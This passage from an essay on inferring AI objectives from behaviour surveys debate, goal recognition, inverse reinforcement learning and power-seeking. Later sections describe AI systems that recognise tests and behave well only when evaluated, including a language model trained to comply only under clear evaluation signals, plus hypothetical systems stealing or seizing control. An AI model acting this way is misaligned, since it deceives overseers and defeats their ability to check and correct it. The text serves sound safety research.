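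Wei also observes that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. A teacher with an answer key can mark a mathematics competition without solving the problems, and a programmer with a thorough set of tests can check code without reading it. But somebody has to make the key or the tests first. No preparation would let us check the diet without waiting to see what happened to the people who ate it, and many plans for changing the world are more like the diet in this way.

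### Why a winning plan is hard to check

Chess plans don't fit the NP pattern either. Suppose an engine reports a forced checkmate in three moves and shows you the first one. To verify the mate, you still have to check what happens after every possible reply. The defender replies twice before the mate, so if there are 30 legal moves each time, you have to check 30 × 30 = 900 lines of play. A forced mate in ten has nine rounds of replies, which makes 30⁹ lines, or about 2 × 10¹³.

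(These are upper limits. A player in check often has only a few legal moves, and different lines can lead to the same position, so a real proof may be much shorter.)

A claim that the two players *could* reach checkmate if they cooperated would be easy to check, since one list of moves would prove it. A forced mate requires that the engine have a move such that, whatever the defender does, the engine has another move, and so on until checkmate. One winning line doesn't prove this, because the defender might have played differently.

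Complexity theory studies how work grows as problems get bigger, so to apply it to chess, theorists imagine boards of any size. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, which means that deciding who wins from a given position is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in exponential time. Such problems are provably outside P. Most theorists believe they are also outside NP, in which case winning positions don't all have short certificates.

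A weak judge may still be able to check a strong player's plan with help from another strong player. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such a method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, each tries to expose the other's mistakes, and a human decides who won. In the chess example, the judge lets a perfect defender choose the replies to the engine's supposed mate in ten. She then has to follow only one game, with at most ten moves by the engine and nine by the defender. If the engine mates within ten moves, its claim was true, because a perfect defender would have escaped if it could.

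Irving and colleagues give a theoretical version of this result. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly answer any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. With a certificate from a single adviser, the same judge could only handle problems in NP. Theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though they haven't proved that either.

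To do this, the judge has to rely on the defender. If the defender is too weak to find the escape, or is working with the engine, the engine can win the game even though its claim is false.

### One bad case and no bad cases

The same difference between claiming that something exists and claiming that none exists applies to motives. The comparison that follows is an analogy with the definitions above, not a published theorem about motives.

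Suppose that fifty yes-or-no facts describe every situation in which a bank might use an AI system. One fact might be whether anyone is watching, and another whether the system can make payments without approval. There are then about 10¹⁵ possible situations, as many as there were assignments to the formula. If the system would steal money in one of them, a list of fifty answers is enough to show it. Anyone with the list can simulate that situation and see within minutes whether the system steals, though finding the list may have taken years.

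Even so, one theft may not be enough to identify the system's objective. AlphaGo's strange moves could have come from an unfamiliar goal or a mistake, and a payment to the wrong account could be a bug. The tester can investigate by changing the account numbers or blocking the route the money took. If the system finds another way to get the money to the same place, a bug is an unlikely explanation. The tester also has to recognise that the objective is bad, which the AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks is easy. All this assumes that somebody has already suggested what to look for, because working out an unknown objective is a different task with its own difficulties.

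Now suppose the bank wants to show that there is *no* situation in which the system would steal. Finding one safe situation proves almost nothing, and neither does finding a thousand. Say the bank tests a billion situations, chosen at random, and sees no theft. If the system would steal in a fraction *p* of all situations, the chance of a billion clean tests in a row is about

e^(−p × 10⁹).

This falls to 5% when *p* is three in a billion, so the bank can be fairly confident that the true rate is below three in a billion. But that fraction of 10¹⁵ situations is still about three million. If the system steals only when it has an unusually good chance of getting away with it, random tests are unlikely to include any of the situations in which it would steal.

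For any logical formula, an engineer can build a neural network that takes truth values for the formula's variables as inputs and orders a theft exactly when those values make the formula true. The network is harmless only if no values make the formula true, in which case the formula is called unsatisfiable. If every harmless network had a short certificate of its harmlessness, then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate too. Most complexity theorists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have none. If they are right, some harmless networks also lack a short certificate, but the networks that people actually train may not be among them.

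A commenter on the exchange between Christiano and Wentworth drew a similar distinction about plans. He suggested that whether a plan is free of a secret, dangerous message is closer to a coNP question than an NP one, because seeing the plan doesn't make it easy to confirm that nothing is hidden in it.

A second AI system could help here, as it did in chess. It could search for a situation in which the first system steals, and the bank could easily check whatever it found. If it searched perfectly, reported honestly and found nothing, the bank could conclude that no such situation exists. In practice the bank would have to judge how good the second system was at searching and whether it had really tried, so the bank's trust in the first system would depend on its trust in the second.

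The bank could also follow Christiano's advice to send back anything unclear, and refuse any system that didn't come with a proof that it would never steal. Simple programs can sometimes meet this standard. For example, anyone who understands how an ordinary calculator works can confirm that it has no way to make a payment. But the rule only helps if somebody can build a useful system that is simple enough to prove safe, and nobody knows how to do this for a large neural network with access to the bank's accounts.

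For most purposes the bank doesn't need a proof. It doesn't have one for its human employees, and as Christiano argued about fraud, a good chance of catching thieves keeps its losses tolerable. This chance is enough because a thief who gets away with it once does limited damage, and the bank can learn from the loss. Carlsmith worried about a machine that might seize control at its first real opportunity. If checking missed even one situation where the machine would do that, people might not get a second try.

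## Is working out an agent's goal cheaper than planning as well as it does?

A bank that suspects its AI system of stealing knows what to look for, but an observer with no suspicion to test has only the system's actions and must work back from them to an objective. Reading a motive is then an *inverse problem*, which means inferring a cause from its effect. Predicting where a shell will land is a forward problem, while working out from the crater where the gun stood is an inverse one.

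A planning agent looks for actions that will achieve its goal. *Goal recognition* is the inverse problem, in which an observer sees some of the actions and infers the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people understand one another this way. Roughly, an observer has an idea of what a sensible person would do to achieve each possible goal, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which goals fit what the person did.

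Inferring a goal from behavior is the inverse of planning, and an inverse problem can be much harder than the forward one. Mixing two paints is easy, for example, but identifying them from the mixture may take a laboratory. So even if people often guess each other's goals easily, it doesn't follow that finding a goal takes less work than finding a plan.

### Two steps east

Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, showed how to recognise goals with a planner, a program that finds sequences of actions. The observer needs a model of the world, which lists the possible actions with their effects and costs, and a *candidate set*, which lists the possible goals. The 2009 method keeps a candidate only if at least one of the lowest-cost plans for it contains the observed actions.

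This rule is too strict for agents that sometimes waste a step. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), the same researchers describe an agent that crosses an 11-by-11 grid to one of six goals without taking a shortest path. The older rule would drop all six goals, including the one the agent reaches, so they replaced the yes-or-no rule with a probability.

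For each candidate goal, the observer now runs the planner twice, to find the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. Let *D* be the cost with the observed actions minus the cost without them. The chance that an agent with this goal would act as it did is then

1 / (1 + e^(βD)),

where β is a positive number, larger for agents that care more about keeping costs down. If the observed actions save effort on the way to a goal, an agent with that goal was likely to take them.

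An agent starts at (0,0) on a grid, where each step carries a penalty of 1, and takes two steps east. Is its goal A, at (4,0), or B, at (0,4)?

If it wants A, it can carry straight on, for a total cost of 4. To avoid the observed steps it would have to leave the bottom row and come back, which costs 6, so *D* is −2. If it wants B, it has gone the wrong way. The cheapest plan that includes the two steps costs 8 and the cheapest without them costs 4, so *D* is 4. With β set to 1, the chances are

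for A: 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.881

for B: 1 / (1 + e^4) ≈ 0.018.

If the observer thought A and B equally likely beforehand, she now gives A a probability of 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.018), or about 98%, though the agent is only halfway to its goal.

She learns much less from the same two steps if the alternative to A is a goal C at (4,4). The shortest routes to C take 8 steps whether or not they begin with two steps east, so *D* is 0 and the formula gives a chance of 50%. The probability of A is then only 64%.

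Even that 50% is too high for C. Only 15 of the 70 shortest routes to C begin with two steps east, so an agent that picked one of them at random would take those steps 21% of the time. The formula gives a higher figure because it compares the best plan of each kind and ignores how many equally good ones there are. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that this is an approximation and consider it reasonable when agents strongly prefer better plans and the best plans with and without the observed actions are either unique or not equally good.

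With two candidate goals, the observer ran the planner four times. With twenty, she would run it forty times, while the agent, which already has its goal, might plan only once. If this were the only way to work out a goal, doing so would usually take more computation than planning.

### When the agent is the better planner

The observer also has to plan well. Suppose she has overlooked a tunnel that leads from (2,0) to B in a single step. The shortest plan for B that includes two steps east now takes 3 steps, and the shortest without them still takes 4. *D* is therefore −1, and an agent that wanted B would take the two steps east 73% of the time. She should be about 55% sure that the agent wants A, but because she missed the tunnel, she is 98% sure. Like the club player who misread the knight sacrifice, she has ruled out a goal because she couldn't see how the move would help.

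Ramírez and Geffner have some evidence on how much this matters. They took plans for hidden goals, gave their program a fraction of the actions in each, and used it to identify the goal. In four of their six kinds of task, the plans were optimal. They compared a planner that always finds an optimal plan with one that stops at the first plan it finds, and so is often a worse planner than the agent it observes.

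In a delivery task with ten candidate goals, the program was given half of the agent's actions. Both planners put the true goal among the most likely ones every time, but the hasty one took about 5 seconds instead of 813. The hasty planner did worse when the agent was stacking six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the program was again given half of the actions, the better planner always put the true word among the most likely, but took about 24 minutes per problem. The hasty planner took less than a minute but was right only 54% of the time, and only 73% even when the program was given every action.

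So a weak planner may be good enough to work out a stronger one's goals, but this depends on the task. The results are also averages over only 15 problems each.

### Steps that nobody can avoid

A guard can suspect that someone is after the contents of a safe without knowing how to crack it, because any burglar must first get into the room. Planning researchers call such a step a *landmark*, a fact that must become true or an action that must happen at some point in every plan that achieves the goal. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses landmarks to recognise goals without running a full planner. Its simplest method counts how many of each candidate goal's landmarks the agent has already achieved.

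In their example, an agent is stacking blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. The observer sees it lift the E off the A and put it on the D. By then it has passed 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED (60%), 5 of the 10 for BED (50%) and 5 of the 11 for SAD (45%), so RED leads. The observer can pick the leader or keep every candidate within some margin of it. A margin of ten percentage points would keep BED but not SAD. A second method weights each landmark by how much it distinguishes one candidate from the others.

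Finding all the landmarks and ordering them is PSPACE-complete, so in general it is as hard as deciding whether any plan exists. Pereira and colleagues therefore look only for landmarks that are easy to find. To test whether a fact is a landmark, their program removes every action that could bring it about and checks whether the goal is still reachable in a simplified world where actions never undo anything. This check takes polynomial time. If the goal can't be reached without those actions even in this simplified world, it can't be reached without them in the real one, so the fact is a landmark.

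In *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (2016), Pereira and Meneguzzi reported that an early version was substantially more accurate than the best existing method on every available dataset, and ten times as fast. The later work, which used more datasets, reports accuracy comparable to that of rival methods and often higher, again with much faster recognition. This is good evidence for the argument from motives, because here a program can often identify an agent's goal without working out how to reach it.

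The blocks example also shows a weakness. An agent spelling BED would have put the E on the D too, so the two moves don't help distinguish BED from RED. RED is the more likely goal mainly because the R was already free on the table at the start, while the B had another block on top of it.

The method also depends on the observer's list of possible actions. A burglar who can persuade the owner to bring the contents of the safe out to the car doesn't have to enter the room. If the observer hasn't thought of that, she will wrongly treat entering the room as a landmark and suspect him less than she should. People watching a machine with abilities they don't know about could easily make the same mistake.

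### Agents that don't think far ahead

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, argue that an observer who had to know the best way to reach every candidate goal would face an impossible amount of work in all but the simplest settings. They avoid this problem by assuming that the agent doesn't do all this planning either.

They model an agent that searches for a plan until it reaches a limit on how many situations it will consider. The limit varies at random, averaging about 38 with the settings in their main experiments. The agent then follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The search is also slightly random, so the agent sometimes chooses badly.

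The observer is a program running an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It keeps a collection of guesses, each pairing a candidate goal with a partial plan the agent might be following. The main experiments used ten guesses for each goal. As the agent moves, the program gives more weight to the guesses whose plans match what happened. It does more planning for a guess only once the agent has gone past the end of that guess's plan or departed from it.

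In one of their mazes, the agent wants a blue gem, and each key opens only one door. It should collect two more keys first, but it uses the key it has on the nearest door in its way and gets stuck. The program correctly infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a short-sighted agent with that goal might do this. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, methods like Ramírez and Geffner's can't handle such a failure, because they assume the agent can still achieve its goal.

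Many other models allow for mistakes only by adding some randomness to each action. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) argues that this doesn't capture mistakes at the level of goals or plans. For example, a person who walks into the wrong building and rides the lift to the sixth floor is following a mistaken plan, not making a series of random slips.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the program on four tasks: a taxi carrying a passenger across a small grid, a set of mazes with gems, a word-building task with blocks, and a simulation of attacks on computer servers. They compared it with a standard method that tries to work out good behaviour for every candidate goal in advance. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal highest, and its average computing time for each step the agent took.

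| Task | Candidate goals | Plan search, after a quarter of the actions | Plan search, after three quarters | Standard method, after three quarters | Seconds per step, plan search | Seconds per step, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53% | 67% | 92% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Gems | 3 | 74% | 74% | 33% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Words | 5 | 78% | 91% | 56% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Server attacks | 20 | 65% | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

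In the taxi task, which has only 125 possible situations, the standard method was faster and ended up more accurate. But it did no better than chance on the gems and the server attacks. The server task has about 10³⁰ possible situations, and the new program visited about 13,000 of them. (A version of the standard method that saw the agents' routes in advance got every server attack right by the halfway point, but a real observer doesn't have that information.)

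Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested whether the program could infer the goals of agents that plan better than it assumes. In the gem mazes, after three quarters of the actions, it was right 73% of the time about agents that planned as it assumed, 80% about agents that always took the best route, and 90% about agents with a better sense of distance in the maze. In the word task, it was right 80% of the time about agents that planned perfectly, compared with 87% for agents that planned as it assumed. Its accuracy was lowest, at 43%, for agents with a crude idea of how close they were to finishing a word. With moves made by five human volunteers, it scored 79% on the gems and 73% on the words.

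This fits the chess arithmetic, which suggested that a strong engine's goal is easier to read than a weak one's. It is probably the best evidence here that an observer can sometimes read a goal without planning as well as the agent. But the program had a complete list of the moves the agents could make, and the true goal was always one of a few candidates.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the fixed list of goals an important limitation, since people can pursue endlessly many. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a program that builds its own list as it watches an agent. If it sees the agent put an I on an N, it may propose "pink," and it then tests each proposal against the agent's later moves. This takes far less computation than testing every word in the dictionary, but an observer who didn't know the word "pink" would never propose it. People would have the same trouble with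 a machine whose objective involved concepts they lack.

### The baker's problem, backwards

*How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) begins with questions people answer quickly in everyday life, such as whether a woman is feeding a duck or trying to catch it, or whether a footballer is about to shoot left or right. This is odd, because such questions can be extremely hard in general. Suppose someone may have any combination of five wishes. That gives 32 candidate goals, and an observer using Ramírez and Geffner's method would have to run her planner 64 times. With fifty wishes, she would have to run it about 2 × 10¹⁵ times.

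Some hard problems are hard only when one particular feature of them is large. If *n* is the size of the problem and *k* measures that feature, the time needed grows as

f(k) × n^c,

where *c* is a fixed number and *f* may grow explosively. Such a problem is *fixed-parameter tractable*. When *k* is small, a computer can solve it even if everything else about it is big. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, apply this idea to inverse planning, where it could explain how people are so quick at a task that is NP-hard in general. Any such explanation covers only situations in which the right features stay small. A person at a pond with a bag of bread probably has only a few things in mind, but a machine that runs a company might have many.

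*On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (Bulut and Ralphs, 2021) compares the forward and inverse problems. In the forward problem, an agent chooses quantities, some of which must be whole numbers, to get the highest total value within certain limits. In the inverse problem, an observer knows the limits and sees the choice, but doesn't know how much the agent values each thing. She starts with an estimate of those values and looks for the nearest set that would make the observed choice the best one.

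One of their numerical examples could describe a baker. An observer guesses that each cake is worth 2 to him and each loaf −1, then sees him make no cakes and three loaves. If her guess were right, he should have made three cakes and no loaves. So she changes her estimates as little as possible until that plan looks no better than his, which brings both to 0.5. But then the best plan would be three cakes and one loaf, so she adjusts again, to 0.4 for a cake and 0.6 for a loaf. Now no plan beats the three loaves, and she can stop.

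Each time she revised her guess, she had to solve the baker's problem to see what he would have done. This procedure, or a more careful version of it, requires solving that problem only a polynomial number of times. Bulut and Ralphs cite a 2001 result by Ravindra Ahuja and James Orlin, who showed that if an agent's planning problem can be solved in polynomial time whatever the agent values, then its values can be worked out in polynomial time too, at least for two common ways of measuring how near a guess is.

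When planning is hard, inferring the agent's values is neither clearly easier nor clearly harder in the worst case. Deciding whether the agent has any choice worth at least a given amount is NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in NP. The observer has to decide whether any set of values within a given distance of her estimate would make the observed choice the best, and Bulut and Ralphs prove that this is coNP-complete. She can show that no nearby values fit by giving a short list of better alternatives, at most one more than the number of quantities, but to confirm that a choice was the best, she has to know that nothing else would have been better. If the question is instead whether a number is *exactly* the best achievable, the planning and inference problems are complete for the same class.

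The proof that the observer's question is coNP-complete allows for an observed "choice" that the agent couldn't have made, and Bulut and Ralphs stress that the proof depends on this. Someone who watches a real agent sees only what it did, so the theorem doesn't quite cover her case. But a simple example shows that she can face the same difficulty.

Suppose an agent can earn £2 by finding values that make a long logical formula true, or take £1 and leave, and it takes the £1. An observer who knows the agent is a perfect planner wants to tell whether it was trying to earn as much as it could. If the formula has a solution, it was not, or it would have handed one in. If the formula has no solution, a perfect planner that wanted only money would also have taken the £1. So the observer must find out whether the formula has a solution, which is the problem the agent faced. If it had handed in a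 solution, she could have checked it in one pass and concluded that the agent was willing to work for the extra pound.

### Reading a purchasing system

Suppose a company lets an AI system buy its computer equipment, and the system orders far more servers than the company seems to need. The finance director suspects that the system either expects the business to grow or wants the computing power for itself, so she has only two explanations to compare. If she can see what the servers are used for once they arrive, she needs almost no planning to tell which is right, just as the losing chess player doesn't have to analyse a checkmate that is already on the board.

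If the director doesn't want to wait that long, she needs to find an intermediate step that one candidate goal requires and the other doesn't. A system that wanted the machines for itself might have to get their passwords, which a purchasing system has no other reason to do. She can watch for this without knowing much about servers, provided she hasn't overlooked another way to get access.

Suppose the system turns down a much cheaper supplier. It might be favouring the more expensive one, or it might have noticed that the cheaper machines wouldn't work with the company's software. Before she can infer anything from the refusal, she has to find out whether the cheaper deal was any good, which means doing much of the system's job herself.

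## Can behaviour single out one objective?

Suppose the finance director had unlimited computing power. She could quickly work out whether the cheaper servers would have suited the company and find the best plan for every objective the purchasing system might have. Several objectives might still each explain every order the system ever placed. This is *underdetermination*, when several objectives fit all the available evidence equally well.

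Much of the research on this problem belongs to *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which gives a number to each situation or action, and a machine learns a policy that collects as much reward as it can. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell considered the reverse problem, in which an observer sees the policy and tries to recover the reward function. They pointed out that many reward functions can fit the same policy.

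A reward function that gives an agent the same reward whatever happens fits every policy, because no action is better than any other and so all behaviour is optimal. If we require only that a man's behaviour be optimal for his reward function, then seeing him walk straight to the fridge every evening doesn't rule out that he cares about nothing.

Nobody would believe that he didn't care where he went. If he chose among four directions at random, his chance of following the only shortest route for 20 steps would be about one in a trillion. But this calculation assumes that people who don't care choose at random. Ng and Russell suggested preferring reward functions that make the observed policy look much better than the alternatives. The observer adds both the assumption about random choice and the preference among reward functions to the evidence.

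### Two minus signs

What an agent does depends on what it wants and on how it goes about getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second part the *planner*. They treat it as a function *p* that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π:

p(R) = π.

The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π and has to split it back into *p* and *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible for her by assuming she knows all of π, so she can already predict what the agent would do in every situation.

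An observer can't recover a machine's reward from its behaviour alone. Suppose a chess engine has three possible moves, which give it a 90%, 50% and 20% chance of winning. It values a win at 1 and a loss at −1, so the moves are worth 0.8, 0 and −0.6 to it, and it plays the first because it has the highest value. A second engine wants to lose. It values a loss at 1 and a win at −1, so the same moves are worth −0.8, 0 and 0.6. But this engine is systematically wrong about how to get what it wants, and always plays the move with the lowest value. It therefore also plays the first move, and the two engines will choose the same move in every position.

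The same trick works for any agent. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A perfect maximiser of *R* and a perfect minimiser of −*R* act alike. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner always maps that reward function to that policy.

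An observer who prefers simpler explanations still has little reason to reject the ridiculous one, that the machine is trying to lose and always getting it wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A programmer can turn the sensible explanation into the ridiculous one by adding two minus signs, so one program can't be much longer than the other. For the chess engines, the lengths may not differ at all, because "play the move with the highest value, where winning is good" is about as long as "play the move with the lowest value, where losing is good."

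There are other simple explanations that nobody would want. In one, the agent has no preferences and just follows π. In the other, the agent gets a reward of 1 for taking the action π specifies at each moment, and its planner picks whichever action gives the largest immediate reward. A programmer who has π can write either in a few extra lines. Every explanation has to contain enough information to produce π, so these two are about as short as an explanation can be.

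The explanation people would accept is probably longer when the agent is human, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what a buyer really wanted would have to say how much of each offer came from this bias and from each of his other biases. Armstrong and Mindermann also acknowledge that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that someone could invent a language in which the right explanation was the shortest.

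The conjecture matters less for a strong chess engine, which has few biases to describe. The minus signs are as much of a problem for the engine as for a person, but it isn't obvious that an opponent should care about them. If two engines play the same move in every possible position, it makes no difference to her which one she plays. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result by one of its authors, compares this to physics, where two theories that always give the same predictions are interchangeable.

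They stop being interchangeable once somebody changes the planner. If a programmer finds one of the two minus signs and removes it, the engine that wanted to lose will start losing. A machine might also correct its own mistakes as it learns. If it had done no harm because it was wrong about how to do harm, an observer would then have little warning. Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with machines that learn what people want and then pursue it more competently than people do. If such a machine got the sign wrong, it would be very good at producing the opposite of what people wanted.

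### Steps that suit almost any goal

Even if we assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, *instrumental goals* make its final objective hard to infer from its behaviour. These are things an agent pursues because they help with many different final objectives. Money is a familiar example, since a woman who is saving half her salary might be doing so to buy a house, retire early or pay for a divorce.

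Suppose an agent in a building wants to reach one particular room out of a hundred, and an observer thinks each room is equally likely to be its goal. The corridor on the left leads to one room and the corridor on the right leads to the other ninety-nine. The observer can predict with 99% confidence that the agent will turn right. When it does, she can rule out only one room, and the probability of each of the others rises from 1% to about 1.01%. She learns almost nothing about the agent's goal because nearly every goal required a right turn, which is also why the turn was easy to predict.

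*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a general result of this kind. In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available, and an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will tend to head for the larger set of places where it could end up. For AI, the usual examples of instrumental goals are getting money, getting computing power and staying switched on. In the last section, the finance director looked for an intermediate step that only one of her candidate goals required. Instrumental goals can't help her, because most of her candidates require them.

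Philosophers disagree about how similarly agents with different goals would behave. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that some things are useful for many goals from the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. It argues that the usual arguments don't establish the stronger claim. For example, most people sometimes pursue money, but few rob banks to get it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) mentions recent work arguing that agents with different goals may take different intermediate steps.

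These criticisms help anyone trying to read a motive, because if different goals lead to different early steps, those steps are evidence about the goal. But the weaker claim is still a problem, because even an ordinary, harmless step such as earning money is poor evidence about what the money is for.

Inferring an objective from behaviour may also be hardest with the most powerful machines. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that the idea that power is useful for most goals has some truth but may not predict much, because an observer can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it ultimately wants. He thinks the idea predicts more about agents that have a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, observers can most easily predict power-seeking in the agents whose power-seeking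 reveals least about their goals.

### The system that wants to pass

Passing its developers' tests can be an instrumental goal for an AI system too. Christiano made this argument in August 2026, when he returned to lead the Alignment Research Center, which tries to explain how neural networks behave. He thinks current systems are obsessively focused on their immediate task and would seize control only if that helped them finish it. A system with an ambitious goal in the wider world would be more worrying, but it might look *more* aligned with the objectives its developers intended.

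Christiano says AI systems already know when people are evaluating them, so a system that simply wanted its developers to deploy it as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. He adds that if training happened to push a capable enough system towards such a goal, the system's good results could lead further training to reinforce the change. The system might become cleverer without training ever correcting its goal.

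So a good record can even count slightly against a system. Suppose an honest system with a few bad habits passes each test 95% of the time, while one that only wants to be deployed is more careful and passes 99.9% of the time. The honest system has a 36% chance of passing all of 20 tests, and the other has a 98% chance. If the developers initially thought there was a 1% chance that their system only wanted to be deployed, a perfect record should raise this to about 2.7%. These numbers are invented, and a test that the second system was likely to fail would change the result, but Christiano argues that a clever enough system would recognise such a test and pass it.

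The chess engine that tries to win except in one rare kind of position raised a similar problem, but an observer who watched enough games could hope to see the exception. A system that recognises tests will hide its exception from her whenever it is being tested.

### Moving the walls

An experimenter who can't tell two goals apart in one environment can try another. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square called *x*. The agent may like only *x*, or it may also like another square, *y*, a little less, and go through *y* when that doesn't make the trip longer. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the original maze. By moving the walls, the experimenter can find out whether the agent likes *y*, and how much. In their example, the agent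 prefers *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away.

No experiment can distinguish between some reward functions. An agent's reasons to act stay the same if every reward is increased by the same number or multiplied by the same positive number, so four squares worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to squares worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh consider these differences as superficial as the difference between dollars and cents. Experiments also can't rule out an agent that cares about nothing, because it might do anything, including imitate an agent that likes *x*. Their method is allowed to be wrong only about that agent.

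An experimenter with complete control over what each action leads to needs few experiments to learn how much the agent values each situation. She first finds its favourite by making it choose between pairs of situations. Each experiment can test many pairs at once, so it halves the number of candidates. She finds the least favourite in the same way. Then, for each remaining situation, she offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either its favourite or its least favourite. By changing the odds until the agent is indifferent, she learns how much it values staying. With a thousand situations, she would need at most 27 experiments to find every value to within 1% of the difference between the highest and the lowest: ten for the favourite, ten for the least favourite, and seven for the gambles.

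Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. With a single maze, even the best method they tried had a largest error on any square that averaged more than 5. They recommend choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

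The method assumes that the agent acts optimally in each maze. The engine with two minus signs would choose its *least* favourite square every time, and the experimenter would mistake that square for its favourite, no matter how many mazes they used.

It also assumes that the agent cares only about what happens in the maze. Suppose a mouse knows the experimenter will release it into her kitchen if it shows no interest in cheese. It may walk past the cheese in every maze because it wants the cheese in the kitchen. The mouse is still behaving optimally, but the experimenter has left the kitchen out of her model. Moving the walls can't fix this as long as the mouse knows it is in an experiment.

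Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts this in mathematical form. Most earlier results assume that the observed behaviour doesn't depend on the evaluation. He lets an agent's policy depend on any signal correlated with being tested, such as the style of the questions. Two objectives are indistinguishable if everything the evaluator could observe has the same probability under both, however differently they would lead the agent to behave elsewhere. He proves that, under certain assumptions about what agents can do and evaluators can see, good behaviour in a limited set of tests can't single out one objective, and shows only that the agent is one of those that would behave well in those tests.

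Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. Because he trained it to do this, the experiment shows that such models can exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. He accepts that tests can still reveal bad behaviour, but argues that ruling out a system of this kind would take information beyond its inputs and outputs.

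### Ambiguity that does no harm

An observer may not need to know exactly which objective a system has. If she only wants to know whether it would steal, she can stop observing as soon as all the objectives that fit the evidence imply the same answer.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into an exact condition. Let *f*(R) be the data an observer would collect from an agent with reward function *R*, and let *g*(R) be the thing she wants to know. The ambiguity is harmless if, for any two reward functions,

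f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The evidence can answer her question only if any two reward functions that would produce the same evidence also give the same answer. Skalse and colleagues work out what different kinds of evidence can reveal, assuming unlimited data. A reward function is *partially identifiable* when the evidence narrows it down to a group of functions but never to a single one.

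One courier gets £10 when he reaches an office. Another gets £1 for each street he moves closer and pays back £1 for each street he moves away. If both start ten streets from the office and don't mind when they get paid, they earn the same for the same journey and have the same best route. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change in reward *potential shaping*. An observer may be unable to tell which scheme a courier is on, but she doesn't need to know this to predict where he will go, because potential shaping leaves the best policies the same in every environment.

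Other ambiguities are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose that half the servers a purchasing system orders go to head office and half go to a warehouse, at random. One possible reward function gives it 1 point for every server. Another gives it 10 points for a server that reaches the warehouse and takes away 8 for one that reaches head office. Each server is then worth an average of

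0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1

under the second reward function too, so the system would place the same orders with either. Then the company decides to send everything to the warehouse. With the first reward function, a server is still worth 1 point. With the second it is suddenly worth 10, and the system may start ordering as many as it can.

Skalse and colleagues prove that an observer who learns a reward function in one environment may have essentially no information about the rewards for actions whose results have changed. This holds for many kinds of evidence, including the agent's complete policy. The proof assumes that rewards can vary with the outcome of an action, as they do in the server example. The director could protect herself by sending all the servers to the warehouse during a trial, as Amin and Singh would advise. But she would have to think of this beforehand, and the system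 would have to order during the trial as it would if the change were permanent.

If a system can recognise a trial, the trial and the real job are different environments for it, even if the director has made everything else the same. So the ambiguity that was harmless in the trial may cause harm in the real job.

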